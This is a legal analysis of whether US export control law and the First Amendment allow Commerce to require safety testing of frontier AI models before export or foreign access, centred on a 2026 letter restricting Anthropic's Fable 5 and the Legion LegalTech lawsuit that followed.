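Export law mainly governs who gets an item abroad. ECRA gives BIS no general power to decide whether a model is safe enough for Americans to use. If the California developer served only US citizens, there would be no export and BIS would have no license to withhold, even if the model could write effective malware for a criminal in the United States.

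Defenders of the June letter can reply that a model with strong hacking abilities is a national security concern wherever people use it. A flaw in widely used software exposes an American hospital to attackers in every country, including the United States. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the Fable 5 jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

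BIS has good reason to look at what a model can do. The abilities that make a model dangerous in the United States are the ones a foreign intelligence service would want, so a test of those abilities is also evidence about the risk of exporting it. But if the danger would be just as great with no foreign users, an export license doesn't address it, and the government needs a different law. Commerce blurred this distinction in June 2026 when it used a power over exports and Anthropic responded with a classifier that also blocks requests from Americans.

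Congress gave Commerce more power over activities that support weapons of mass destruction. Under ECRA, Americans need a license for activities that may support the development or use of chemical or biological weapons, even if they export nothing. Commerce can notify a single company of this requirement, and Commerce must refuse a license for any activity that would contribute materially to such a weapon. So if CAISI found that a hosted model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, BIS would have a better basis for a letter than it had for one about software flaws. Even then, a court might doubt that offering a general-purpose model to the public counts as supporting a weapon.

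ECRA also has special controls on Americans' activities relating to foreign military intelligence services, which BIS implemented in a January 2021 rule. In December 2022 Congress widened the power to cover "foreign military, security, or intelligence services", the wording now in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*. BIS could use this power to stop a company from knowingly serving a Chinese state security agency over the internet, without having to call the service an export. That would be much narrower than the June letter.

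ECRA also makes comparisons between models legally relevant. Congress wrote that unilateral controls are generally less effective when an item is widely available from foreign sources. It ordered Commerce to set up a process to assess whether a comparable foreign item would make a license requirement ineffective. Anthropic's claim that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 is therefore relevant to the law as well as to the policy. BIS could assess that claim far better if testers had run the same tasks on both models.

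### Conditions and fees

The statute is clearest about license conditions. Congress told Commerce to require licenses as appropriate, "including imposing conditions or restrictions" on the people involved, and to obtain whatever information it needs to carry out the statute. Requiring an evaluation of a model's cyber abilities before its weights go to Norway fits both powers, because the result helps BIS judge what a thief could do with the copy. It is more doubtful that BIS could require a developer to give CAISI early access to every future model, including those the developer never plans to send abroad, because that condition is less closely tied to the export.

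Congress also expressed the nonbinding view that BIS should generally decide applications within 30 days, while BIS's own rules allow 90.

The government can't charge applicants for the tests. ECRA bars any fee in connection with the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. If BIS waited for a CAISI report before deciding on an application, a bill from CAISI to the developer would look very much like a forbidden fee. Congress would have to fund those tests or amend ECRA.

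BIS can probably still require developers to hire private laboratories, as the January 2026 rule requires of chip exporters. The laboratory charges for its own work, and the government receives nothing. A developer might object that the payment is effectively a fee because it can't get a license without paying, but by that reasoning, what lawyers charge to prepare the application would also be a fee.

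Payment in kind is riskier. Anthropic promised in June 2026 to supply computing power for government testing, but not as part of a license application. If BIS required a similar contribution for a license, the developer would have a decent argument that the contribution was a fee.

### The process for emerging technologies

Section 4817 of Title 50 gives Commerce a separate power over "emerging and foundational technologies". ECRA's list of definitions doesn't include the phrase, but Congress did set out how the government should apply it:

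1. The President leads an interagency process, with Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, to identify technologies that are essential to national security and that certain other controls don't already cover.
2. The agencies draw on public and classified information. They consider how far the technology has developed abroad, what controls would do to research in the United States, and whether the controls would work.
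3. The process must include a period for public notice and comment.
4. Commerce sets controls on the technologies identified. With some exceptions, it must at least require a license for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo.
5. The State Department proposes the same controls to the international groups that coordinate export policy. If a group hasn't adopted them after three years, the responsible US agency may decide whether to keep them anyway.

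Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* describes a complaint from a commission that advises Congress on China. The commission said the Commerce Department had asked for comments on emerging technologies in 2019 and on foundational ones in 2020, but still hadn't carried out the law.

### The two authorities behind the June letter

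Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) and on section 744.22(b) of the EAR. Both are awkward foundations for a worldwide license requirement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote section 744.22, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers*, to keep items away from military intelligence agencies in a short list of countries. The version last updated in February 2025 names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and adds two BIS country groups, which include Iran and Cuba. BIS may tell a company that "specific exports" need a license because of an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to one of these agencies.

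The government's best argument is that diversion often runs through a third country. A Russian officer could easily use a Canadian's account, and a license requirement that covered only direct exports to Russia would not address that. The argument seems right, and nothing in the section limits BIS to exports that go directly to a listed country.

But "specific exports" does not naturally describe every export to everyone. Commerce would have to believe that each foreign user posed an unacceptable risk of passing the model to, say, Russian military intelligence. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the people Commerce cut off included staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, who were then evaluating the models.

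BIS's definition of a military-intelligence end use is also narrow. It covers activities such as developing, operating or repairing items on the US Munitions List, or certain military items on the Commerce list, in support of an intelligence or reconnaissance arm of the armed forces. Hacking a hospital with a chatbot's help may not involve any such item. China's Ministry of State Security is a civilian agency, and BIS covers such agencies in a different section.

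Section 744.22 would be a poor basis for a testing requirement because BIS reviews applications under it with a presumption of denial. A developer with excellent test results would still face that presumption, even for a customer in Canada. The section could reasonably support a license requirement for the listed countries, and for particular customers or places where BIS has evidence of diversion, but probably not for every foreign person.

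Section 4817 expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", so a letter to one company is a permitted method. But the controls can cover only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", meaning through the interagency process with its comment period. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, has said that the letter had no interagency review, and Commerce doesn't appear to have publicly identified frontier models as an emerging technology.

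The government could answer that an interim control must, by definition, come before the process ends. It could add that BIS requested comments in 2018 on a list of broad categories that included AI. However, Congress may have meant interim controls to fill the gap between identifying a technology and publishing a full rule, which fits the statute's wording better. And in its 2018 request, BIS asked whether some kinds of AI should count as emerging technologies without deciding that any did.

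*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the June 18 letter from members of Congress to Lutnick, asks for the factual basis for finding a risk of military-intelligence use. It also asks whether Commerce followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, why Commerce thought it could skip it.

Commerce might have done better with section 4813(a)(15), which the members also mentioned. It provides for telling people "individually by specific notice" that they need a license to export, and it doesn't mention military intelligence or emerging technologies. But Congress told Commerce to "establish and maintain processes" for these notices, and a court might hold BIS to the processes it has established in Part 744, which mostly concern particular end uses and users.

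### What a published rule would fix

A public rule would fix most of these procedural defects. BIS could take frontier models through the section 4817 process, or list their weights under its general power to maintain a control list, which ECRA lets it use without public comment. Either way, developers could read the standard in advance, and BIS wouldn't have to present a worldwide control as a measure against a few military agencies. The President would also have to explain the change beforehand to one committee in each house of Congress, under section 4821 of Title 50.

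The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published proposals on the same subject before. Its 2024 proposed rule, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*, would revise its military-intelligence controls.

Publication wouldn't turn remote use into an export, or bring the safety of domestic products within ECRA's purposes. It also wouldn't lift a ban on controlling "informational materials", such as books and films. In section 4813(b), Congress forbade Commerce to use ECRA to control items that the sanctions statute protects, and it repeated the ban for emerging technologies. Harvard Law Review is therefore mistaken in treating the ban as a limit on sanctions law that export controls lack. The protection has an exception for some exports controlled on national security grounds, but the exception refers to the export law that ECRA replaced,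 so its present reach is unclear. It is also unclear whether a model or its answers count as informational materials.

### What a court can review

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is the general law on how federal agencies make rules and how people can challenge them. It lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or have too little evidence behind them. But in section 4821, Congress exempted BIS's work under ECRA from almost all of the APA, except for hearings on civil penalties. A developer therefore can't ordinarily ask a judge whether the government's evidence about a jailbreak was good enough.

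The exemption is old. A National Academies Press volume notes that the Export Administration Act of 1979 was the only major export control statute to have it. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* shows that Congress balanced the exemption in that law by stating that it intended the public to have a chance to comment on new controls where practicable. Congress put no such statement in section 4821.

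People can still sue on the ground that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute. The second kind of claim is hard to win, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared it to a Hail Mary pass. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed to decide whether ECRA allowed Commerce to penalize FedEx for unknowingly carrying illegal exports, but FedEx lost. A Chinese textile company that challenged its place on the Entity List also lost that year. The court asks whether an agency plainly violated a clear and mandatory command, which is much harder to prove than that the agency misread the law.

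The outcome therefore depends heavily on how clearly Congress wrote each limit.

| Limit in ECRA | How clear is it? | What it might block |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce may act only to further "all of the objectives" in the policy statement | Vague, since few controls could serve every objective at once | Probably nothing by itself |
| The agencies must identify an emerging technology, with public comment | Clear, except about when interim controls may start | A letter about a technology that nobody has identified |
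| The power covers exports, reexports and transfers | Clear for files, disputed for remote use | A license requirement for chatting with a model |
| Commerce may not control informational materials | A clear ban with uncertain scope | Perhaps a control on a model's answers |
| No fees for license applications | Very clear | Charges for government tests |

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes and to decide for themselves what the law means. This should help a developer that disputes BIS's view of "export", but perhaps only to a limited extent, because the Court relied largely on the APA's judicial review provisions, from which BIS is exempt. The ruling would matter most if the government prosecuted a developer for ignoring a letter, because a judge would then have to decide what ECRA means before anyone could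 be convicted. Few executives would risk prosecution, since an individual faces up to 20 years in prison.

Under the **major questions doctrine**, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. Requiring permission before foreigners may use a product with hundreds of millions of users looks like such a power, especially as Commerce had never claimed it before. The doctrine is a much weaker objection to requiring a test before weights are exported to Norway, because Congress plainly authorized export licenses and conditions on those licenses. Some justices also doubt that the doctrine applies to national security.

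The Supreme Court's most relevant recent decision is *Learning Resources v. Trump*, which held six to three in February 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main sanctions statute, doesn't let the President impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine; the others thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The case shows that the Court will enforce the limits of a trade statute even when a president invokes an emergency. It doesn't threaten conditions on real exports, because ECRA mentions licenses and conditions, whereas IEEPA doesn't mention tariffs. It is more worrying for the theory behind the June letter, which depends on stretching a general word to cover a service.

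Judges can treat national security claims very differently, as they did in Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon over its blacklisting. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for public criticism and had not acted on a credible threat. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". But a divided appeals panel in Washington accepted the Pentagon's security concerns as a justification, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither case was about exports. If BIS's record were just as slim, the APA exemption would make it harder for a company to challenge BIS on that basis, though the company could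 still bring a constitutional claim of retaliation.

### Legion's lawsuit

The one known court challenge to the June letter came from an Anthropic customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models, sued the United States in federal court in Washington on June 23, 2026. The Next Web reports that Legion's developers included Canadians working in Canada, so the letter affected its staff directly as well as through Anthropic's decision to shut the models off for everyone.

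Legion claimed that the directive exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the court to set the directive aside and sought a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the government from enforcing it during the case. Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic didn't join the suit but thanked the administration for working with it to resolve the matter.

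The ECRA claim looks like the strongest of the three. Legion could argue that Commerce had controlled something that wasn't an export and had skipped the process in section 4817. The exemption in section 4821 would apply to the APA claim unless the court decided that an order outside ECRA's limits wasn't an exercise of power under ECRA. The sanctions statute matters mainly because it protects informational materials, a protection Legion also invoked.

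No court ruled on these arguments before Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, a week after Legion sued. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on July 1 that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5. No government response to the complaint or court ruling appears to be public.

The government would have had a good argument that the case was moot, because federal courts can't decide disputes that are over and Legion had asked the court to remove an order that no longer existed. Legion could have replied that a defendant can't usually escape a lawsuit by stopping something it is free to start again, and Commerce had expressly reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement. It could also have argued that no court could review an 18-day shutdown before it ended. But Legion would probably have needed to show that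 another letter was likely to affect its own business, and a new letter might concern a different developer's model.

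## First Amendment objections

A testing requirement could fit within ECRA and still violate the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Developers can at least get this objection into court, because Congress exempted BIS from most ordinary judicial review but not from constitutional claims. The objection has four premises:

1. Computer code can be speech.
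2. Weights are like code in the ways that matter.
3. Requiring a license before someone shares speech is a prior restraint.
4. Courts presume that prior restraints are invalid.

If all four premises hold, a court would start by assuming that BIS can't require a license for weights, whether or not the license requires testing. Courts have generally accepted the first premise since about 2000. The second is doubtful, and the last two have exceptions that a carefully written license rule could use.

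### The cases on code

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition, and three Americans sued over the licenses it demanded.

Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing the source code printed in the book. The State Department let him export the book without a license but required one for the disk. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled against Karn. The judge assumed that the code was speech, but found that the government was controlling it because of what it could do on a computer, not because of its ideas. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the government had moved these controls to the Commerce Department, without ruling on the speech claim.

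As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a license to publish the source code and, at first, even his paper about it. A district court held that the code was speech and the licensing system unconstitutional. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their methods precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that source code is different because it can control a computer, but the judges held that expression doesn't lose its protection because it also has a functional use.

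The Bernstein opinion is no longer precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it nearly five months after issuing it and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government loosened its rules before the rehearing and won in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing, meaning enough of a personal stake to sue. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, says instead that the government settled. He adds that other courts have cited the opinion widely even though it has no legal force.

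The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) still binds lower federal courts, but only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a license, but not an electronic copy containing controlled code. A trial judge found code more functional than expressive. The ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous* celebrated the reversal, in which all three appeals judges held that the First Amendment protects source code as a way of exchanging ideas about programming. The judges didn't strike down the export rules, but sent the case back because Commerce had just relaxed the rules. They also said courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in controlling it.

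In the copyright case Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and film studios sued under a law against such tools. The federal appeals court in New York agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law targeted what the program did.

In 2013 the State Department told the company Defense Distributed to take its files for 3D-printed guns offline. The federal appeals court that covers Texas refused in 2016 to suspend the State Department's rules while the company's lawsuit continued, because it found that the possible harm to national security outweighed the company's interest. The court did not decide whether the files were speech. One judge dissented and, as Rozenshtein notes, cited Corley. The government settled in 2018, and states then sued to stop the release. In the company's separate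 case over a New Jersey law, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in 2025 that purely functional code falls outside the First Amendment, and that judges must look at the particular code and how people use it.

| Case | Was the code speech? | Who won? | Force today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karn (1996) | The judge assumed so | Government | Little, since an appeals court sent it back |
| Bernstein (1999) | Yes, as source code | Bernstein | None, but courts still cite it |
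| Junger (2000) | Yes, as source code | Junger, in part | Binding in four states |
| Corley (2001) | Yes | Film studios | Binding in New York, Connecticut and Vermont |
| Defense Distributed (2016) | Undecided | Government | Binding in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but only on temporary relief |
| Defense Distributed (2025) | Not if purely functional | New Jersey | Binding in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware |

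The debates after the encryption suits settled that the government can control intangible code, as Hoefer writes. The constitutional limits on that power are much less settled, because the government relaxed its encryption rules before the Supreme Court or a full appeals court had to decide.

### What code says and what it does

Most of these cases depended on why the government was regulating the code. If a law restricts speech because of its message, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must show that it has a compelling reason and that the restriction is the narrowest that will work, and it usually loses. If the law restricts something expressive because of its practical effects, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny. The government needs an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the law must not burden much more speech than necessary. If no speech is involved,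 almost any sensible reason is enough.

A license that depends on how well a model carries out cyberattacks seems to regulate the model's function. The harm comes from software that breaks into a computer, and it would be the same if nobody read the model's output. At the other extreme, a license that depended on whether a model criticized the President would plainly regulate its message.

Biology tests are harder to classify. When a model explains how to grow a dangerous virus, a person has to read the explanation and act on it, so the danger lies in the information. A developer could argue that such a test examines what the model says and therefore calls for strict scrutiny. The government could cite Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project, in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups expert advice, even when the advice was only speech. The Court applied a more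 demanding test than intermediate scrutiny but gave weight to the government's judgment about national security. On that reasoning, a narrow test for detailed help with weapons would probably survive, but a test for "harmful content" in general would be much less likely to.

In TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American market. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's prediction that China could exploit data on 170 million Americans. The ruling would help BIS defend a license requirement based on what an adversary might do with stolen weights. But the Court was reviewing an act of Congress supported by a long record and stressed that its ruling was narrow, so BIS could expect less deference for a letter to one company.

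### Are weights like code?

Rozenshtein argues against First Amendment protection for model weights. Programmers write source code partly for each other, and anyone who knows the language can follow it. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and even an expert has to run the model or analyze its billions of numbers with other software to understand them. On this view, courts should treat weights as much closer to object code than to source code, because they are mainly instructions for a machine.

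A developer might reply that weights express information about how the model works. Rozenshtein answers with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If an object counted as speech just because people can learn about it by examining it, the First Amendment would cover everything.

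Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely partly on a misreading of the Bernstein appeal, which they take to have ruled out protection for object code. The Ninth Circuit judges said in a footnote that they had no opinion on object code, because Snuffle didn't involve any. The trial judge had thought that object code was protected too, though later courts have not followed her.

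An article in Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to strict scrutiny under the First Amendment because they are models of "pure speech", made from writing in order to produce more writing. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) compares developers' choices of training data, alignment goals and guardrails, which shape a model's output, to the editorial control that the Supreme Court recognized in Moody v. NetChoice.

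In Moody (2024), the Court said that a social media company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A developer that trains a model to be polite, cautious or politically neutral does something similar. But the Court left open how it would treat a feed that only responds to users' behavior, and Justice Barrett wondered whether a company still expresses anything when it lets an AI tool make the choices. A model's answers depend on both the training and the prompt, so developers can cite Moody but can't be confident that it protects them.

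Weights can't be denied First Amendment protection just because they are unreadable, since nobody can read the numbers in a film file either, and the film is protected. But a film file contains a fixed work that somebody made, whereas weights contain no particular message until someone enters a prompt. A video game is a closer comparison, because the player helps to determine what happens, and the Supreme Court has held that video games are protected. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on weights might violate users' rights for this reason, even if the weights themselves are not speech.

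He also allows that weights might deserve some protection as scientific data, since they are in a sense a compressed version of the model's training data. Someone might also publish weights to protest AI regulation. Publishing them would then carry a message, but the government could still restrict it under intermediate scrutiny.

The second premise is therefore only partly true. The fact that source code is speech probably doesn't make weights speech, but restricting weights can burden the speech of people who make or use a model. The burden depends heavily on what the developer wants to do with the weights. The breadth of BIS's rule also matters, because the training code and research papers that go with a model have a much stronger claim to First Amendment protection than the weights do.

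### When a license is a prior restraint

Courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after publication, because a licensing official can suppress speech before anyone hears it, and speakers may censor themselves to stay in the official's favor.

The leading case on procedure is Freedman v. Maryland (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the system gave a film exhibitor too little protection against a wrong decision. It required three safeguards:

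- The official must decide within a short, fixed time.
- A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
- The censor must go to court to suppress the film and must prove that it is unprotected.

In Bernstein, the Ninth Circuit found that the export rules failed the first two requirements of Freedman v. Maryland, a time limit on licensing decisions and prompt judicial review, so it didn't need to decide on the third. BIS had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline, and applicants couldn't challenge a final refusal in court. The court also objected that officials could refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", a standard that barely limited their discretion.

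Those objections still apply to much of the EAR. BIS has the same 90 days, and ECRA rules out most court review. If BIS restricted the publication of weights, its procedure would be much like the one Bernstein successfully challenged. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic gave even less protection, with no deadline for ending the restrictions and no published standard for meeting them.

The doctrine has narrowed since Bernstein. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Chicago didn't need Freedman's safeguards for permits to hold large events in its parks, because the city did not consider what anyone planned to say. It still needed clear standards and some court review. The Bernstein judges had thought it irrelevant whether a licensing system was neutral about content. BIS could now argue that a license based on a model's hacking ability is closer to a park permit than to film censorship.

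BIS could also argue that export licensing is a general law, like a building code that applies to newspapers along with everyone else. That argument is fairly strong for a rule covering every item sent to a military intelligence agency. It is weaker for a control list entry written for weights, and weaker still for a letter to one company, because such a letter gives officials an easy way to punish a critic.

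The encryption-era cases remain relevant. In *Cozy Inn v. City of Salina* (October 2026), the Tenth Circuit upheld a ruling for a restaurant owner who had challenged the Kansas city's handling of a sign permit as a prior restraint.

Mark and Scher expect courts to allow an approval system for releasing models, even if the First Amendment covers them, as long as the system has adequate procedures. They call such a system an "administrative prior restraint". They think a ban on publishing AI research would face the much harsher test for classic prior restraints, which requires the government to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The government failed that test in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after others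 published similar information.

An evaluation could help BIS meet this test by providing specific evidence about a particular model, but it would rarely be enough by itself. Showing that a model can help a novice with several steps of making a pathogen doesn't show that releasing the model will immediately cause an outbreak. BIS would do much better to rely on good procedures than on such a narrow exception.

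### Private transfers, public releases and users

The First Amendment claim is weakest when the California developer sends closed weights to its own data center in Norway. The developer isn't telling anyone anything, and its customers could get the same answers from a server in Virginia. In 1978, a federal appeals court in California upheld controls on a comparable transfer, after Edler Industries had helped a French firm make missile parts. The court read the law narrowly, to cover technical data directly related to military equipment, and held that the government could restrict this kind of help to foreign companies. Courts would probably apply very light review, or intermediate scrutiny at most, to a required evaluation before the Norwegian transfer.

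The claim is somewhat stronger if the developer sends the weights to university researchers in Paris, because the exchange then has a scholarly purpose. The Bernstein judges also thought that cutting a speaker off from a foreign audience raises First Amendment concerns, just as cutting off a domestic one does. But the researchers could often study a model that stays in the United States, and BIS could reduce the burden by exempting small research transfers.

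When a developer publishes weights for anyone to download, the decision on an export license would in practice determine whether Americans could have the model too, because a file on a public website reaches foreigners and Americans alike. If the license were denied, researchers, hobbyists and companies that build on the model would lose access. Some developers also publish weights to make a point about openness. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the government only a "narrow path" for regulating open-weight models.

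A short test before publication might survive a First Amendment challenge if BIS limited it to the most capable models and said in advance what result would block a release. An outright ban on publishing weights would be much harder to defend. Export controls currently exclude published material, which avoids most of the First Amendment problem. BIS would lose that protection if it applied the controls to published weights.

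When access to a model's answers is at issue, the people with speech rights are mainly its users. Barthold points out that the right to receive information doesn't depend on whether the source has rights, so an American can claim a right to a model's answers even if the model has none. Scholars disagree about how strong this claim is. Alexander Tsesis argues, in a paper abstract carried in Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026), that language models lack the intention and reason behind human speech, and that this matters to whether the First Amendment covers their output. Salib takes a middle position, arguing that AI outputs aren't protected speech but that the First Amendment gives weaker protection to tools that help people speak and listen, such as loudspeakers.

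Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that a chatbot can express an opinion that its user and everyone at the company would reject. It is hard to call that opinion the company's message. But the user can still read it, argue with it or quote it in an essay, which is enough to support the claim that restricting a model burdens its users.

The Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution, so a French user in Paris couldn't bring a First Amendment claim. An American in Paris could, and so could an Indian engineer living in San Francisco. Because the June letter applied to foreign nationals in the United States, it was more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a control on foreign countries alone. Americans lost access too. The government could argue that this was Anthropic's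 choice, but a judge might not be persuaded, since the letter left the company with no practical alternative.

thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who wrote that month that the most important legal questions in AI all concern the First Amendment. Ball wanted lawyers to stop relying on "code is speech" and look for cases showing that people express themselves by making, distributing and using frontier models. That seems the right advice for opponents of the June letter, which took away the use of a model but had nothing to do with publishing code.

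The demand for new safeguards raises a further problem if a developer's guardrails are editorial choices, because a government that withholds a license until the developer changes them is influencing what the model will say. The government could easily defend doing this to require a classifier that blocks working exploit code, but it would have a much harder time defending it if officials withheld a license to change how a model discusses an election.

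### Informational materials

Congress has given some information more protection than the First Amendment requires. The Berman Amendment bars the President from using IEEPA, a sanctions law, to regulate "informational materials", which include books, films and news feeds. Congress added the amendment to IEEPA in 1988 and broadened it in 1994 to cover any format or medium.

ECRA has no such ban of its own but incorporates IEEPA's by cross-reference, along with its national security exception. BIS might satisfy the First Amendment with better procedures or a stronger reason, but not this limit. If weights were informational materials and no exception applied, BIS couldn't require a license to export them, and so couldn't make testing a condition of the license.

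Neither model weights nor a model's answers fit the category neatly. Treasury, which runs most sanctions, limits the protection to materials that already exist at the time of the transaction. Finished weights meet that condition, but they are mainly useful for running a model and aren't much like a book. An answer is much more like a book, but it doesn't exist until somebody asks for it. Courts might reject Treasury's reading, since they no longer defer to agencies on what a statute means.

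Legion LegalTech made the informational-materials argument in its complaint over the June letter. According to Harvard Law Review, Legion devoted five paragraphs to it, and both Fable 5 and its answers are arguably informational materials. Commerce's letter did not cite IEEPA, so Legion would have had to rely on ECRA's cross-reference to IEEPA. No court ruled on the argument.

Two rulings in 2020 would have given Legion some support. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked parts of the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok, partly because it would have indirectly restricted the videos that users share, which the judges considered informational materials. An AI model fits that category less well, because most of its answers go privately to one customer and many are working code or office documents. Still, the rulings show that judges will apply the limit on restricting such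 materials to an online service even when the government claims a security threat.

### Designing a license that could survive

Vagle's proposal to build First Amendment protections into any licensing system offers a way around the uncertainty about whether weights are speech. The system would have a good chance of surviving if judges later decide that they are, and it would give developers clear rules and a way to challenge mistakes even if judges decide otherwise.

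*Freedman* and *Bernstein* suggest that to build those protections into an evaluation requirement, BIS would have to publish the abilities it tests for and the results that lead to refusal, so that officials couldn't use licensing to punish a company they disliked. Secret cyber tests would make this harder, but BIS could publish the threshold and keep the test questions classified.

BIS would also need a firm deadline. In 1971 the Supreme Court read Freedman's requirements into a customs law on obscene imports by giving the government 14 days to go to court and the court 60 days to decide. A 90-day review followed by an open-ended referral to the President is much slower. The pauses that would allow time for a serious evaluation are also a weakness, because BIS could extend them by asking for more tests. A better rule would set a fixed deadline, perhaps 60 days for both the evaluation and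 the decision, and let the developer publish or export if the government missed it. Officials who needed longer could ask a judge for an extension.

Congress would probably have to provide the court review, because BIS can't repeal its own exemption from it. A judge should be able to examine the test results, in private if they are classified, and decide whether they meet the published standard. Under Freedman's third safeguard, the government would have to prove that they do. It is unclear whether a license for weights would need that safeguard, since the Supreme Court has been more willing to drop it when applicants are likely to sue for themselves, and frontier developers can afford lawyers.

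A 60-day limit may be too short to find a capable model's dangers, and a default in the developer's favor could allow the release of a dangerous model because CAISI was short of staff. It therefore makes sense to reserve the full set of safeguards for public releases and access to a model's answers, where the speech claims are strongest, and to allow a longer review for private transfers of weights. This departs slightly from the spirit of Vagle's proposal, but it keeps the safeguards where courts are most likely to require them.

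Reporting requirements raise a separate objection, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. The Institute for Law & AI describes a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026 but warned that xAI might eventually win, and the company has appealed. Giving test results to BIS in confidence is a smaller burden than publishing them, and the results are directly relevant to the license. If BIS required developers to publish their own assessment of how dangerous a model is, it would invite a challenge similar to xAI's.

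## What an export-based testing requirement would miss

Suppose courts accept every step of the government's legal argument, including the claim that answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, and BIS then requires an evaluation before it licenses any frontier model. The requirement would still apply only when a developer deals with a foreign country or a foreign person, and many of the dangers that evaluations look for involve neither. (Developers could also still publish their weights to avoid a license, unless BIS changed its rule on published items.)

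### Models offered only to Americans

A developer would escape the test if only US citizens and green-card holders used its model and worked on it, because it would export nothing. But if even one foreign engineer opened the weights, that would be a deemed export, and the developer would need a license, and therefore a test, whoever its customers were. A frontier developer with no foreign persons on its technical staff would be unusual. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading labs as high as 70%. Many foreign-born engineers are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the EAR don't treat as foreign persons, so the paper overstates the effect when it infers that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the labs' engineers out of their own best models.

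The developer might be able to avoid the test without giving up its foreign staff. It could let a few citizens handle the weights and have everyone else use the model through an interface, which is also good security practice. That would be enough to avoid the test if BIS counted only opening the file as a release. If BIS also counted using the model, as Commerce did in June 2026, the developer would have to keep its foreign engineers away from the model entirely, and most developers would probably rather take the test. BIS would also have to abandon its 2025 policy of exempting permanent employees of American and allied companies.

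Export law is narrower than the June shutdown suggests. Americans lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. A developer that checked passports at sign-up could comply with the same letter by cutting off only foreigners, and keep selling an untested model to Americans. As companies get better at checking nationality, a rule about foreigners will do less to protect people in the United States.

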